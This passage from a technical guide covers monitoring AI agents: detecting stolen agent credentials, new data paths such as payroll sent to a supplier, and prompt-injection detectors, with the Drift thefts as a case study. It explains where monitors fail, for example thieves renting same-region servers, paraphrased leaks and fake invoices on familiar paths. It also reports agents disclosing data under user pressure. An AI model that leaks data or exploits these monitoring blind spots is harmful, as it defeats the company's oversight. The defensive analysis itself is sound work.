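With agents, that last machine is often far from where the company would say the agent is located. An agent on the company's own cloud servers may reach the internet through a shared gateway or a security firm's proxy. If the model vendor hosts the agent, the vendor's servers may call the accounting application, which then records the vendor's address. If the company moves the invoice agent to such a platform and the vendor's servers are in Virginia, the application will record an American origin every night, although the ledgers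 and the people responsible for them haven't moved.

A region check can also miss the use of stolen credentials, which is worse than a false alarm. Anyone can rent a server for a few cents in the cloud region where the invoice agent runs, and a thief who uses the agent's credentials from that server will appear to be in the right country.

### Choosing a key for the origin

The monitor can instead use the network operator as its key. Each large network has a registered number, and a lookup gives the operator's name, such as a cloud provider or a home broadband company. A third option is the cloud region. The big cloud providers publish the address ranges for each region, so this lookup is more dependable than a general geolocation table. The narrowest key is a list of expected exit addresses, the few through which the company's agents connect to outside networks.

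Suppose the invoice agent always leaves through two fixed addresses in its provider's Irish region. The table shows which keys would raise an alert.

| Event | Country | Network operator | Cloud region | Expected exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses the credentials from a home connection in Dublin | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief rents a server from the same provider in the same region | No | No | No | Yes |
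| The company moves the agent to the provider's German region | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| An engineer replaces the gateway, which gets a new address | No | No | No | Yes |
| A planted instruction makes the agent read the Singapore ledger | No | No | No | No |

Checking requests against a list of expected exit addresses catches both thieves, but it also raises an alert whenever an engineer changes the network without updating the list. The check is still worthwhile for an agent with fixed exits, since such changes are rare and somebody at the company can confirm them. The company can also have the accounting application refuse requests from other addresses, so that the monitor has only failed attempts to report.

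The list of expected addresses offers less protection when a vendor hosts the agent. The vendor probably routes other customers' traffic through the same addresses, so someone who stole the agent's credentials and has an account on the platform might reach the accounting application from an expected address.

No origin key helps with the case in the last row, because the agent itself makes the request from its usual location. Origin mainly helps to identify stolen credentials as the cause of an unexpected Singapore read.

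Published rules use several of these keys. The *Prebuilt detection rules reference* from Elastic, a search and security software company, includes a rule for an identity's first exploratory calls to AWS from a VPN operator's network. A rule in detection.fyi, a catalogue of detection rules, raises an alert the first time a particular combination of cloud account, user and network operator appears in a request for the account's password policy. In Palo Alto Networks' *Analytics Content Version 2025.03.26* (2025), the detector that best fits agents covers calls made with a cloud server's attached identity from outside the server's region. It doesn't need a long history because the expected region is the server's own.

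### When "impossible travel" fails

An impossible-travel rule divides the distance $d$ between two sign-ins by the time $t$ between them:

$$v=\frac{d}{t}.$$

An impossible-travel rule raises an alert if $v$, the apparent speed between two sign-ins, is faster than a person could travel, for instance above an airliner's 900 km/h. A company might run copies of an expenses agent in Dublin and Frankfurt, about 1,090 km apart, under one agent identity. If the copies sign in two minutes apart, the apparent speed is about 33,000 km/h, and the rule will raise an alert every day that both copies run.

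The same rule is too lenient for an agent that runs in one place. Suppose someone copies the invoice agent's token during its nightly run in Dublin and uses it from Singapore 14 hours later. The distance is about 11,200 km, so the implied speed is 800 km/h, which a person could reach by plane, and the rule raises no alert. But the invoice agent runs only in Dublin, so a request from Singapore is equally odd however much time has passed.

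Both cases call for a test of location rather than speed. Each running copy gets its own token and list of expected exits, and a token that appears anywhere else triggers an alert. The expenses agent's copies then stop triggering alerts about each other, and the stolen token triggers one on its first use in Singapore. This works only if the log records the token or the copy as well as the agent identity.

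Timing can also help detect activity in new regions. One of the warning signs for finance agents in KPMG's *Your money, their agent* is an API key (a credential that programs use) turning up in an unfamiliar place or at an impossible time.

### Google's and Microsoft's location detections

Google Cloud raises a "New Geography" finding when a user or a service account (an account for software) connects from an unusual location, based on the caller's IP address. According to Google Cloud's *Persistence*, the finding includes the address, its estimated location, the account's typical locations and the length of the baseline period. In the example, an account that usually connects from the United States connects from Belgium for the first time in 30 days. With a baseline that short, a twice-yearly test of switching to a standby data centre would look new each time.

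A second version, "New Geography for AI Service", covers access to Google's AI services. Google Cloud's *Overview of Event Threat Detection* rates both versions as low severity by default and lists only Admin Activity logs as their source. These logs record changes to resources and settings, while separate Data Access logs record reads of data, so neither finding should trigger if a thief uses an agent's account from a new country and only reads a database. Google also has rules for AI agents, such as one for an agent that saves company data outside the organisation, but none of them is based on location.

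Google treats activity from some networks as more suspicious than activity from a new country. A successful database login from a known anonymising address produces a high-severity finding, and that rule uses Data Access logs.

Microsoft Sentinel, a service that collects security logs and searches them for threats, compares a country with the history of the user, of the user's peers and of the whole organisation, or "tenant". If someone signed in from Singapore as the invoice agent, the fields might look like this:

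| Sentinel field | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `FirstTimeUserConnectedFromCountry` | True | The agent has always connected from Ireland |
| `CountryUncommonlyConnectedFromAmongPeers` | True | So have the other invoice agents |
| `CountryUncommonlyConnectedFromInTenant` | False | Accountants in Singapore sign in every day |

The first two fields describe the event well. The third value is not reassuring, because it reflects people whose location is unrelated to the agent's. Sentinel has equivalent fields for the network provider, which are probably more useful for an agent.

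Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)* includes a sample query that combines the first two fields, but only for failed sign-ins. A thief with a working token would not produce a failed sign-in, so a company that adapts the query for agents should include successful ones.

Sentinel ranks a user's 20 closest peers based on security groups, mailing lists and other factors, and gives more weight to small groups. Agents are unlikely to be on mailing lists, but the company could put the invoice agents in their own small security group. Microsoft describes the calculation for users, so the company should check what it produces for an agent identity before relying on it.

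Sentinel can also report a new country together with other changes. In an example from Microsoft, it flagged an account that created an AWS login password for the first time, from a new country and with unfamiliar client software.

Elastic publishes innocent explanations for a new country along with its rules. Elastic's *Unusual Country For a GCP Event* (2025), a rule for Google Cloud that the company last updated in September 2026, lists these:

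- manual troubleshooting or reconfiguration
- changes to automation scripts or workflows
- adoption of new services
- expansion into new regions
- more working from home
- users who travel often

The version for Microsoft's cloud, Elastic's *Unusual Country for an Azure Activity Logs Event*, lists the same causes. The last two apply to people, so a list for agents should replace them with new proxies, standby data centres and vendors that move their servers. The rule flags countries that are unusual for the type of action, not for the account. If administrators in Singapore perform an action daily, an agent's first use of it from Singapore may not stand out.

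Google, Microsoft and Elastic give no detection or false-alarm rates for these detections in their documentation, for people or for agents.

### Model requests that change region on their own

The region that processes an agent's requests can change even when the agent's behavior, prompt, code and credentials stay the same. Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running language models, offers *cross-region inference*, which spreads model requests over several cloud regions. The customer chooses an inference profile, which lists the regions AWS may use. AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* gives the example of a request made in northern Virginia, which AWS may process there, in Ohio or in Oregon, depending on traffic, demand and available capacity.

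By default, stored data remains in the region where the request started, but the prompt and the model's answer may travel to the region that processes them. However, for models that require AWS to keep prompts and answers to detect abuse, AWS stores them in the destination region. If the invoice agent uses such a model and its prompt contains suppliers' bank details, routing could leave a copy of those details in a region outside the agent's declared scope, even though the ledger hasn't moved.

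According to AWS, CloudTrail, its log of calls to AWS services, records the region that handled a request in the `inferenceRegion` field of `additionalEventData`. The default event history goes back 90 days. Bedrock has a second endpoint for model requests, and AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* explains that calls to it appear under a different event source, `bedrock-mantle.amazonaws.com`, so a monitor that filters only on the older source will miss them.

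A first-seen rule handles this routing badly. If an engineer switches all 200 finance agents to a profile with three European regions, each agent can trigger an alert the first time AWS uses each of the other two regions, for up to 400 alerts in total.

Waiting for the baseline to fill may not solve the problem. If AWS sends only one request in 20,000 to the third region, and an agent makes 12,000 model requests a month, the chance that a month of history contains no request to that region is

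$$\left(1-\frac{1}{20{,}000}\right)^{12{,}000}\approx e^{-0.6}\approx 0.55.$$

The overflow region is then likely to appear first during a busy month-end close, when nobody has time to look into it.

The profile lists the possible regions, so the company should copy that list into the declared scope and raise an alert only when `inferenceRegion` lies outside it or the agent starts using another profile. A change of profile deserves more attention than any single routing decision, because a one-line edit to the agent's settings can be enough to replace a European profile with AWS's global one. AWS lets administrators restrict an account to named profiles, which would stop that edit from taking effect.

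Blocking one region within a profile is less practical because requests fail when AWS tries to send them there. A company that needs all processing in Ireland should call the model in Ireland directly and accept less spare capacity at busy times.

The safety filters around the model may be routed separately. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports cross-region inference* (2025) announced that customers can opt in to cross-region inference for Guardrails, the AWS service that checks prompts and answers against a customer's policies. If the company opts in, a filter might process an invoice in Frankfurt even though the model ran in Ireland, so the scope should cover the filters too.

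### Legal duties that depend on the region

A change of region can matter legally even when no attacker is involved. Chapter V of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area. To make such a transfer, a company needs either a European Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately or safeguards such as approved contract clauses, unless a narrow exception applies. The restriction covers routing personal data from Ireland to Virginia but not between Ireland and Germany.

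The Singapore read moved data in the other direction. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act requires an organisation that sends personal data abroad to ensure a comparable standard of protection there. Most supplier records concern companies, but a sole trader's bank details are personal data, so the rule could apply to the invoice agent's read.

Accounting records can have their own residency rules. Germany's Fiscal Code lets companies keep electronic books in other EU countries but requires the tax authority's approval to keep them outside the EU. Moving the German ledger to Singapore could therefore break the law even if the agent was authorized to access it. Alerts about storage and processing regions should reach whoever handles compliance with these rules, because a security analyst who finds no intruder may close the alerts.

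### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, an attacker used stolen tokens to copy data from hundreds of Salesforce customers. The tokens belonged to Drift, a sales chat product made by Salesloft. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* describes Drift as a third-party AI agent. Customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, and anyone holding a token could use the connection it belonged to. For the customers, the case resembles the theft of a deployed agent's credentials from an outside supplier, rather than misbehavior by the agent itself.

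*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the campaign, dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. The report lists 20 IP addresses that the attacker used. One belonged to AWS, one to the hosting company DigitalOcean, and the other 18 were exit nodes of Tor, a network that hides the source of traffic by passing it through a chain of volunteers' machines. The destination website receives only the address of the last machine, the exit node.

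A rule keyed on the network operator should have flagged this attacker's 18 Tor exit nodes, because a business integration has no obvious reason to use Tor. Whether a rule keyed on country flagged them would have depended on where each volunteer's machine was. The operator rule would have missed the AWS address if Drift's own traffic also came from AWS. A list of Drift's expected exit addresses would have caught all 20, provided that Salesloft gave its customers such a list and kept it current.

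Larsen and colleagues at Google listed 20 addresses and advised victims to search for any Tor traffic as well. Astrix Security's *Critical Update* (2025) then reported 180 more addresses, all Tor exit nodes, behind an AWS account that the firm linked to the attacker. A customer that searched only for Google's 20 could have missed activity from the others. Checking for traffic from outside a list of expected exit addresses doesn't require knowing which addresses the attacker used.

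Investigators could not tell from the addresses where the attacker was, because Tor hides that, or how the attacker had obtained the tokens. To find out what the attacker took, they needed the log of queries. The attacker first counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a customer's Salesforce data, then retrieved users' details and up to 10,000 cases in one query. Afterwards the attacker searched the stolen data for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. The attacker also deleted the query jobs, but the logs survived.

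Checking the storage region would not have revealed the theft, because the thief read the data from its usual location through a connection that was allowed to read it. The access came from new origins, which was a signal of the theft, but Google's account does not report whether any victim's own monitoring noticed them during the ten days it lasted. The case therefore does not show how often companies acted on that signal.

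## Detecting new paths for sensitive data

In the Drift thefts, the source of the requests was new. Sensitive data can also take a new path between familiar places.

### The tenth pair

Suppose the company also runs a reporting agent. It reads from 12 sources, among them the payroll ledger and the approved timesheets, and writes to eight destinations, among them the finance director's folder and the mailbox of a staffing supplier. That allows 12 × 8 = 96 pairs of source and destination, of which the agent normally uses nine. Part of its history looks like this:

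| Source | To the finance director's folder | To the staffing supplier's mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll ledger | Every month | Never |
| Approved timesheets | Never | Every week |

Suppose an agent emails payroll data to a supplier for the first time. A first-seen rule that tracks individual resources raises no alert, because the payroll data and the supplier are both already among the 20 resources on its list. A rule that tracks pairs of resources does raise an alert, because this pair is not among the nine on its list.

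Permissions don't prevent this, because the agent needs both the payroll ledger and the mailbox for its ordinary work. The company could replace it with two agents, one that reads payroll but can't send mail outside the company and another that writes to suppliers but can't read payroll. This is better than monitoring where it is practical. But many reports need to combine data from several sources, so some risky combinations of access will remain.

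The email doesn't require an attacker either. The supplier might ask how its rates compare with what the company pays its own staff, and the model might answer. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents generally recognised obvious secrets such as passwords and API keys, but sometimes disclosed information when the context was more nuanced or a simulated user was pushy. In one scenario, the user pressed for supplier information that the agent wasn't authorised to disclose.

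Most new pairs will still be legitimate. The Good–Turing estimate works for pairs as it does for ledgers. If two of the nine pairs each appeared in only one of the last 60 runs, the company should expect a new pair about once every 30 runs.

### From log entries to a graph

Detecting the tenth pair takes several steps. The first is *data classification*, assigning each piece of data to a class such as payroll or bank details. The simplest way is to classify by source, so that everything from the payroll ledger counts as payroll data, regardless of its content. Data from a source that mixes classes, such as an inbox, has to be classified by field or by content.

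Inspecting content works well for detecting data with a fixed format. An international bank account number contains check digits that a random string would match only about once in 97 tries. Card numbers have a weaker check, which one in ten random numbers passes, so a long invoice number may look like a card number. A salary has no fixed format, so "71,400" could equally be an invoice total.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system that registers each sensitive record before the agent starts, along with its category, the person it concerns and the recipients who may have it. People can enter the recipients by hand, or software can infer them from contacts or existing access lists. Using access lists saves a lot of work here because nobody has to decide on all 96 pairs. If the staffing supplier has no right to open the payroll ledger, that pair is denied by default.

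The access records already show what each tool call read and wrote. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends also recording which later steps used each result.

Linking a read to a later write is hard because the order of tool calls doesn't reliably show where the written data came from. Suppose the agent reads payroll at 02:10 and timesheets at 02:11, then sends an email at 02:12. The email could contain payroll data, timesheets, both or neither, even though the order suggests timesheets. *AgentTrails* (2026) points out that a tool call may reuse something from many steps earlier, and that neighbouring calls may be unrelated.

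When data moves as a file, the file's identifier or hash links the calls. For text, *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) links two calls if the other call's arguments contain either the first 50 characters of one call's response or any word of more than four characters from the response's first five words. The rule skips responses longer than 1,000 characters to avoid chance matches, so it would skip a full payroll export, the most important response in this example.

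Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, have the agent report its sources instead. They add fields to each tool in which the model must state where every argument came from and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. Their software removes these fields before the tool runs. The model's answers are unreliable if it is under the influence of a planted instruction, so the software also searches the raw text of earlier results for each value. This catches a model that attributes an account number to the user when the number came from an email. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that such checks reduce but do not remove the dependence on the model's own report.

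The links form a *provenance graph*, a map of where each value came from. Its nodes are the user's request $u$ and the tool calls $c_1,\dots,c_n$. If the result of $c_j$ supplied argument $a$ of a later call $c_i$, the graph contains an edge

$$c_j \xrightarrow{\;a\;} c_i .$$

The graph for the payroll email might look like this:

```text
payroll ledger      --> build_table --> send_email: attachment
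supplier contacts   ------------------> send_email: recipient
approved timesheets ------------------> send_email: body
```

The names of the arguments matter. Supplier contacts have always provided the recipient, and timesheets often provide the body. The only new thing is that payroll data leads to the attachment. To find it, the monitor follows the edges backwards from each write to every source that contributed:

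```text
before each write w:
    for each source s that leads to w in the task's graph:
        key = (agent, s, data class, destination of w)
        if key is not an approved pair:
            open an alert, with higher severity outside the company
        else if the steps from s to w differ from approved routes:
            open an alert
```

The last condition covers sequences of steps. Suppose an agent sends payroll data to a pension adviser every month after a tool has removed the names. If the agent skips that tool one month, the names go out with the data, even though the source, the destination and the pairing of the two are all familiar. The approved entry should therefore include any step that makes the path acceptable.

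What an agent does after a transfer can also make the sequence suspicious. Sequeira and Iqbal give the example of an email agent that forwards a message and then deletes it, which might be an attacker removing the evidence. Their rule-based detector records the sequences of up to four tool calls that came before an action in harmless traces, and checks new actions against those sequences.

### When the model rewrites the data

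So far the payroll data has kept its original form, but a language model rarely passes text on unchanged. Suppose the payroll ledger lists a coordinator's salary as €71,400 a year, the timesheets record 1,700 hours of work for her that year, and the agent tells the supplier that "our own coordinators cost about €42 an hour". Searching the message for her name or for 71,400 finds nothing, but anyone who knows that the company has only one coordinator can now work out her salary.

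*Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) reports on 200 labelled outputs, 100 of which disclosed sensitive content. Exact matching missed 12 of those 100, in which the content had been paraphrased or compressed.

*AgentLeak* (2026) found a much larger gap. It searches first for planted markers, then for known formats such as card numbers, and finally has a language model judge whether the meaning leaked. The markers accounted for 8% of detections, the formats for 10% and the judge for 82%. These shares depend on the search order, since each method counts only leaks that the earlier ones missed, and the judge's share includes any mistakes it made. The 82% also isn't all paraphrase, because the first two methods miss sentences copied word for word unless they contain a marker or a formatted number.

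The most thorough attempt to follow data through a model comes from Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*. Their program, NeuroTaint, audits an agent's log after the run. For each sensitive action it works out which earlier sources could have reached it, then applies a series of tests:

1. It looks for a random marker that it added to the source's text.
2. It measures how much of the wording the source and the output share.
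3. It compares their meaning.
4. It cuts the source into short passages and compares each one, because a single sentence in a long document has little effect on the meaning of the whole.

For meaning, it uses *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. If $e(s)$ and $e(d)$ are the embeddings of the source and the output, then

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{e(s)\cdot e(d)}{\lVert e(s)\rVert\,\lVert e(d)\rVert},$$

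and a value of at least 0.60 normally counts as a match.

Data can also influence an action without appearing in it. If the reporting agent reads a list of planned redundancies and then cancels the supplier's training order for one team, the supplier may infer that the team is being cut, even though none of the list's text left the company. When the other tests find nothing, NeuroTaint replaces the source with a neutral placeholder and asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action. The answer is another model's prediction, and its stated confidence isn't a calibrated probability.

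Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios built on 20 agent frameworks. In 200 of the scenarios, content from an untrusted source reached or influenced a sensitive action. NeuroTaint caught 187 of these and raised 16 false alarms on the other 200. The table breaks down the 200 positive scenarios by the evidence needed to detect them.

| Evidence | Scenarios | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Planted marker | 15 | 15 |
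| Shared wording | 45 | 45 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 75 |
| One passage in a long source | 15 | 15 |
| Influence without shared content | 40 | 37 |

Most of the misses involved repeated paraphrasing, which gradually made the output less similar to the source. Most of the false alarms came from outputs that shared the source's topic or that the model could have written from general knowledge. Same-topic false alarms would be a nuisance in a finance department, where nearly all the material covers related subjects.

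Another reason for caution about the 16 false alarms is that Cai and colleagues report a much stricter similarity threshold, 0.95, for what they call "safe-control policies". Judging by the name, that probably means the scenarios in which nothing should be found. If so, the program had an advantage in those tests that it wouldn't have in use, since a company doesn't know in advance which runs are safe.

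NeuroTaint also needs the full contents of tool calls and the model's reasoning traces, which many companies will not want to keep for payroll tasks. The scenarios involve attackers' text entering the agent, whereas the payroll email sends company data out. A company can define its own sources and actions, but the published results don't measure how well the program would work with payroll data.

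### Content inspection, labels and the cautious rule

*Content inspection* checks whether the agent's output resembles sensitive data. It needs no support from the agent's tools, and the company can install it at a single exit. It can miss sensitive data that has been rewritten, as with the €42 an hour.

Another approach is to label sensitive data and keep the label on every copy. If a program copies payroll rows into a table, the table also gets the payroll label, and the mail tool can check the label before it sends anything. The system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* works this way. When it can't determine whether a recipient may have the data, it queries a separate language model, which receives only the sensitive records involved and the proposed message. Because that model doesn't receive the rest of the agent's conversation, a persuasive supplier has less opportunity to influence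 its answer.

Labels work well in ordinary programs, where each output comes from identifiable inputs. Inside a language model, nobody can reliably trace which inputs affected which words. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this an open problem. The usual answer is a cautious rule that treats everything the model writes as containing everything it has read. If the inputs have the sets of labels $L_1,\dots,L_n$, the output gets

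$$L_{\text{out}}=L_1\cup L_2\cup\cdots\cup L_n .$$

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which describes a system called FIDES, uses this rule and calls it sound (it never loses a label) but possibly over-conservative.

| What the agent sends to the supplier after reading payroll | Content inspection | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| The payroll table | Alert | Alert |
| "About €42 an hour" | Probably no alert | Alert |
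| A question about a missing timesheet | No alert | False alarm |

The cautious rule can also hide new paths, which is a worse problem for detection than the false alarm in the last row. Suppose the reporting agent reads all 12 sources at the start of its run and then writes to all eight destinations. The rule assigns every source to every destination, so after one night the baseline contains all 96 pairs, including payroll to the staffing supplier. If the agent later does send payroll data to that supplier, the monitor won't flag the path as new.

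The company can avoid much of this by giving the agent a fresh context for each report, so that it reads payroll data only when it writes a payroll report. FIDES can also store a payslip in a variable and show the model only the variable's name, so the model's output doesn't need the payroll label. The FIDES paper mentions, but does not use, a more permissive method that finds the inputs that influenced an answer, has the model generate the answer again from only those inputs, and labels the new answer based on them.

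Cai and colleagues used FIDES as their comparison system and treated a path from source to action as strong evidence of a flow. FIDES raised 106 false alarms on the 200 harmless scenarios and missed 92 of the other 200. The false alarms are unsurprising. The misses are less informative because 40 of them come from four frameworks on which FIDES raised no alerts. That looks more like a problem with the set-up than with the rule.

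Combining the methods makes sense for the reporting agent. The cautious rule can select which messages to outside recipients to check, and content inspection can rank them by priority. A message with a low similarity score still needs a check, since a model can disclose a salary in words that look nothing like the ledger.

### More data, or more sensitive data, on an old path

A pair that the company approved for one purpose can later carry quite different data. Suppose the reporting agent sends a pension adviser 14 department totals from payroll each month. In October it sends the salaries of all 1,940 employees, with the same source, class and destination as in September.

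For each pair, the monitor should therefore store details such as the number of records, the number of distinct people and the fields included. File size is a poor substitute. At 30 bytes a row, 1,940 salaries take up about 58 kilobytes, which is smaller than many image files. In this example, the jump from no named people to 1,940 is much clearer than any change in size.

Detecting slow transfers requires a running total. If an agent sends an adviser 50 employees' records in each of 39 emails, it never exceeds a limit of 100 records per message, but the adviser ends up with records for everyone on the payroll. Counting the distinct people whose data has gone to one destination in a quarter would reveal this.

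Data can also become more sensitive while its volume stays the same. If a department shrinks to one person, its total in the monthly report is that person's salary, though the report still has 14 rows. The company could set a minimum group size, say five, and treat totals for smaller groups as personal data. If the agent adds a column of bank account numbers, the new field should count as a new class of data on that path, even though it comes from the same ledger.

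With five data classes, the 96 pairs become 480 combinations, so the company might use the detailed key only for destinations outside its control, where a mistake is hard to reverse.

### Agent memory and transfers between agents

Many agents keep a memory, a store of notes that they write in one session and read in another. On Monday the reporting agent reads payroll and notes that the supplier's coordinators cost 12% more than the company's own. On Thursday, in a different task, it uses the note in an email to the supplier. Linking reads and writes within each task misses the transfer from payroll to the supplier, because the payroll read and the email are in different tasks. Thursday's task shows only the pair "memory to supplier mailbox", which may be familiar if the agent consults its notes before every email.

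NeuroTaint addresses this by storing a label for the data's original source with anything the agent writes to memory, and restoring that label when the agent reads the note again, even days later. In Cai and colleagues' test, it missed two of the 30 scenarios in which data crossed sessions or agents.

Labels in memory can accumulate over time, as they do under the cautious rule, because agents often condense old notes into new ones. A summary of 50 notes inherits the labels of all 50. Separate memories for payroll work and supplier work would keep the labels informative.

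Transfers between agents split a path in a similar way. Suppose a payroll agent sends the reporting agent a summary every month, and the reporting agent emails the supplier every week. If the summary ends up in one of those emails, it has taken a new path from payroll to the supplier, even though neither agent has done anything new. To detect the path, the monitor has to join both agents' graphs using the shared workflow's identifier and compare the original source with the final destination.

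The monitor should also count the second agent as a destination. Once that agent receives the summary, the data is in its context and perhaps its memory and logs, even if its final report contains none of the data. *AgentLeak* tests seven channels in multi-agent systems, including internal channels that a check of the final output would miss. If the second agent belongs to another company, the records may stop at the handover, so the monitor should treat any message to that agent as data leaving the company.

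### How TraceAegis learns an agent's workflow

*TraceAegis*, the detector that caught the swapped steps in a workflow, also learns the conditions under which an agent makes its usual calls. Developers at the National University of Singapore and the technology company Ant Group designed it to work without the agent's prompts or reasoning, so it uses only the order of the calls and each tool's input and output.

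The program begins by arranging the tools in levels. One of the test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It first fetches a list of symptom keywords, then asks for a recommendation, then retrieves checklists from the recommended departments. A patient with ankle pain and psychological complaints might produce either of these traces:

```text
keywords -> recommendation -> orthopaedics -> psychiatry
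keywords -> recommendation -> psychiatry   -> orthopaedics
```

The program first sets each tool's level to its earliest position in any trace. Orthopaedics comes third in one trace and psychiatry third in the other, so both get level three, meaning their order doesn't matter. The program then lowers levels wherever they conflict with a trace, and repeats this until nothing changes. It then splits each trace into short units, in this case keywords–recommendation–orthopaedics and keywords–recommendation–psychiatry.

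A language model then derives *behavioural rules* from the units. One trace might show that knee pain led to orthopaedics, and another that arm pain did. The model merges traces with the same sequence of tools into one rule, in this case that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

To check a new trace, the program splits it the same way. A unit that has not occurred before is a structural anomaly. If all the units are familiar, a language model compares their conditions with the rules, so a referral to the ear, nose and throat department for foot pain fails this check even though the tools ran in the usual order.

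The payroll email could pass the structural check. If the agent reads every ledger with one tool and sends all its email with another, then reading a ledger, building a table and emailing it is a familiar sequence. Detecting the problem requires a rule about which recipients may receive data from which ledger.

This method doesn't work well for agents that work in loops. If the invoice agent reads an invoice, then a ledger, then the next invoice, the published algorithm puts both tools on the top level, because it moves any tool that comes before a top-level tool to that level too. The profile therefore loses the order within the loop. To keep that order, a company would first have to split the log into one trace per invoice.

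### What the TraceAegis tests measured

The researchers built two test agents, the hospital agent and one that sends a car manufacturer's purchase requests to the right division and submits them. For each agent, they generated 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces contained unfamiliar sequences, caused by improper requests or malicious tool responses. The other half followed familiar sequences but had the wrong content, such as a patient with back pain referred to psychiatry or a request for an auditing service sent to the equipment division.

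The researchers compared TraceAegis with five language models that judged the traces on their own, and also ran TraceAegis with each of the five. They did not compare it with another kind of detector, such as a simple list of previously seen sequences.

The paper reports precision, recall and accuracy but no false-alarm rate. Together, those figures imply that each test used about 300 normal traces alongside the 300 abnormal ones, so we can calculate the false alarms. The table gives the results for the two models the researchers chose for further experiments.

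| Agent and model | Model alone: caught | Model alone: false alarms | TraceAegis: caught | TraceAegis: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, GPT-OSS-120B | 78% | 2% | 97% | 8% |
| Hospital, DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 5% | 96% | 3% |
| Purchasing, GPT-OSS-120B | 49% | 2% | 93% | 6% |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 4% | 93% | 7% |

TraceAegis caught many more anomalies, but in three of the four cases it also raised more false alarms. Its performance depends heavily on the model it uses. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B-IT, it raised false alarms on about 36% of the hospital agent's normal traces.

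For the purchasing agent, TraceAegis caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences with every model. It caught 130 of the 150 familiar sequences with wrong content with either model in the table, but only 64 with Gemma. The payroll email is more like these familiar sequences, which were harder to catch.

The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. On the hospital data with DeepSeek-V3, the full system scored 0.965, compared with 0.908 without the behavioural rules and 0.756 without the levels. With GPT-OSS-120B, removing the levels cut the score from 0.948 to 0.499. Rules learned from whole traces mixed several departments, and one rule left out a department.

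In the company's red-team exercise, TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 altered sequences (94.3%) in an agent that searches code for vulnerabilities. One type of attack replaced an ordinary link with a script that opened an outside connection, creating a new data path. The team ran the attacks in an authorised sandbox, according to the paper's appendix, although the paper describes the detection as "in the wild". The paper gives no false-alarm figure for the exercise.

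These results are limited because the researchers constructed all of the anomalies. They created sequences that broke the order and content that broke the rules, which are the two things the detector checks. Real misuse may not fit these categories so neatly. The constructed traces also differ in length from normal ones. The hospital agent's normal traces averaged 4.7 calls, compared with 3.4 for the unfamiliar sequences and 6.6 for those with wrong content, so a detector could probably catch some of the anomalies by counting calls. Both agents also follow fixed workflows, and an assistant that answers open-ended requests would produce far more unfamiliar units in ordinary use.

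### Results on unfamiliar tasks

*Agent-Sentry* includes a test of that last problem. Sequeira and Iqbal collected 5,380 traces from seven agents for work such as banking, travel and email. Of these, 2,081 contained successful prompt injections. Their detector first classifies each action using 17 features of the provenance graph, such as the share of arguments that came from untrusted sources. If the result is unclear, it checks whether the recipients, accounts and similar values appeared in earlier harmless runs and came from a trusted source. A language model classifies the remaining 3% or so of actions.

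In cross-validation on these traces, the detector blocked 96.8% of attacks and 3.6% of harmless runs. On the hand-written tasks of two existing benchmarks, which were not in its training data, it blocked 90.9% of attacks but also 35.6% of harmless runs. Some of the harmless runs it blocked used new sequences of tools. In others, the user had left the details to a file, for instance by asking the agent to pay whatever bill the file contained, and the detector classified this as an injection.

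Zavrak also found that attack detectors score much higher on tasks that appeared in their training. A company therefore learns little from a detector's results on last month's tasks about how it will handle a new assignment.

| Test | Caught | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *TraceAegis*, hospital agent, DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 3% |
| *TraceAegis*, purchasing agent, DeepSeek-V3 | 93% | 7% |
| Sequeira and Iqbal, familiar benchmark | 97% | 4% |
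| Sequeira and Iqbal, unfamiliar benchmarks | 91% | 36% |
| Cai and colleagues, 400 scenarios | 94% | 8% |

The tests in these rows used different agents and definitions of an attack, so their results can't be used to rank the detectors. Attacks also made up about 40% to 80% of the traces in every test, a far higher share than a company would see.

Methods that look for new paths can't detect an attack that uses a familiar one. Sequeira and Iqbal admit that their detector won't reliably stop a fake invoice that looks just like a real one but contains the attacker's account number. The invoice agent copies account numbers from invoices into the payment file every night, so the path is both in scope and familiar. Only a comparison with the supplier's known bank details would show that the number is wrong.

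## Estimating false alarms and setting thresholds

Harmful accesses are rare in ordinary use, so most of a company's alerts will be false alarms, meaning alerts that needed no action. Some will misreport what happened, and others will correctly report harmless activity. The company should count the two kinds separately because they need different remedies.

### Wrong alerts and harmless ones

A detector error is an alert about something that didn't happen. For example, the company gives the German ledger a new code and the monitor reports a new ledger, or an outdated table lists a Dublin server as being in Virginia. A *benign true positive* is an alert that correctly reports new activity, but the activity is legitimate. For example, the owner adds the second Irish ledger to the invoice agent's scope, and the monitor sends an alert when the agent first reads it.

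An engineer can fix a detector error by correcting the table of codes or locations, without making the monitor less sensitive. But the rule that flagged the second Irish ledger worked as intended, and loosening it enough to stop such alerts would probably also stop the alert about Singapore. The monitor instead needs more information, such as the new version of the scope or a record of the change.

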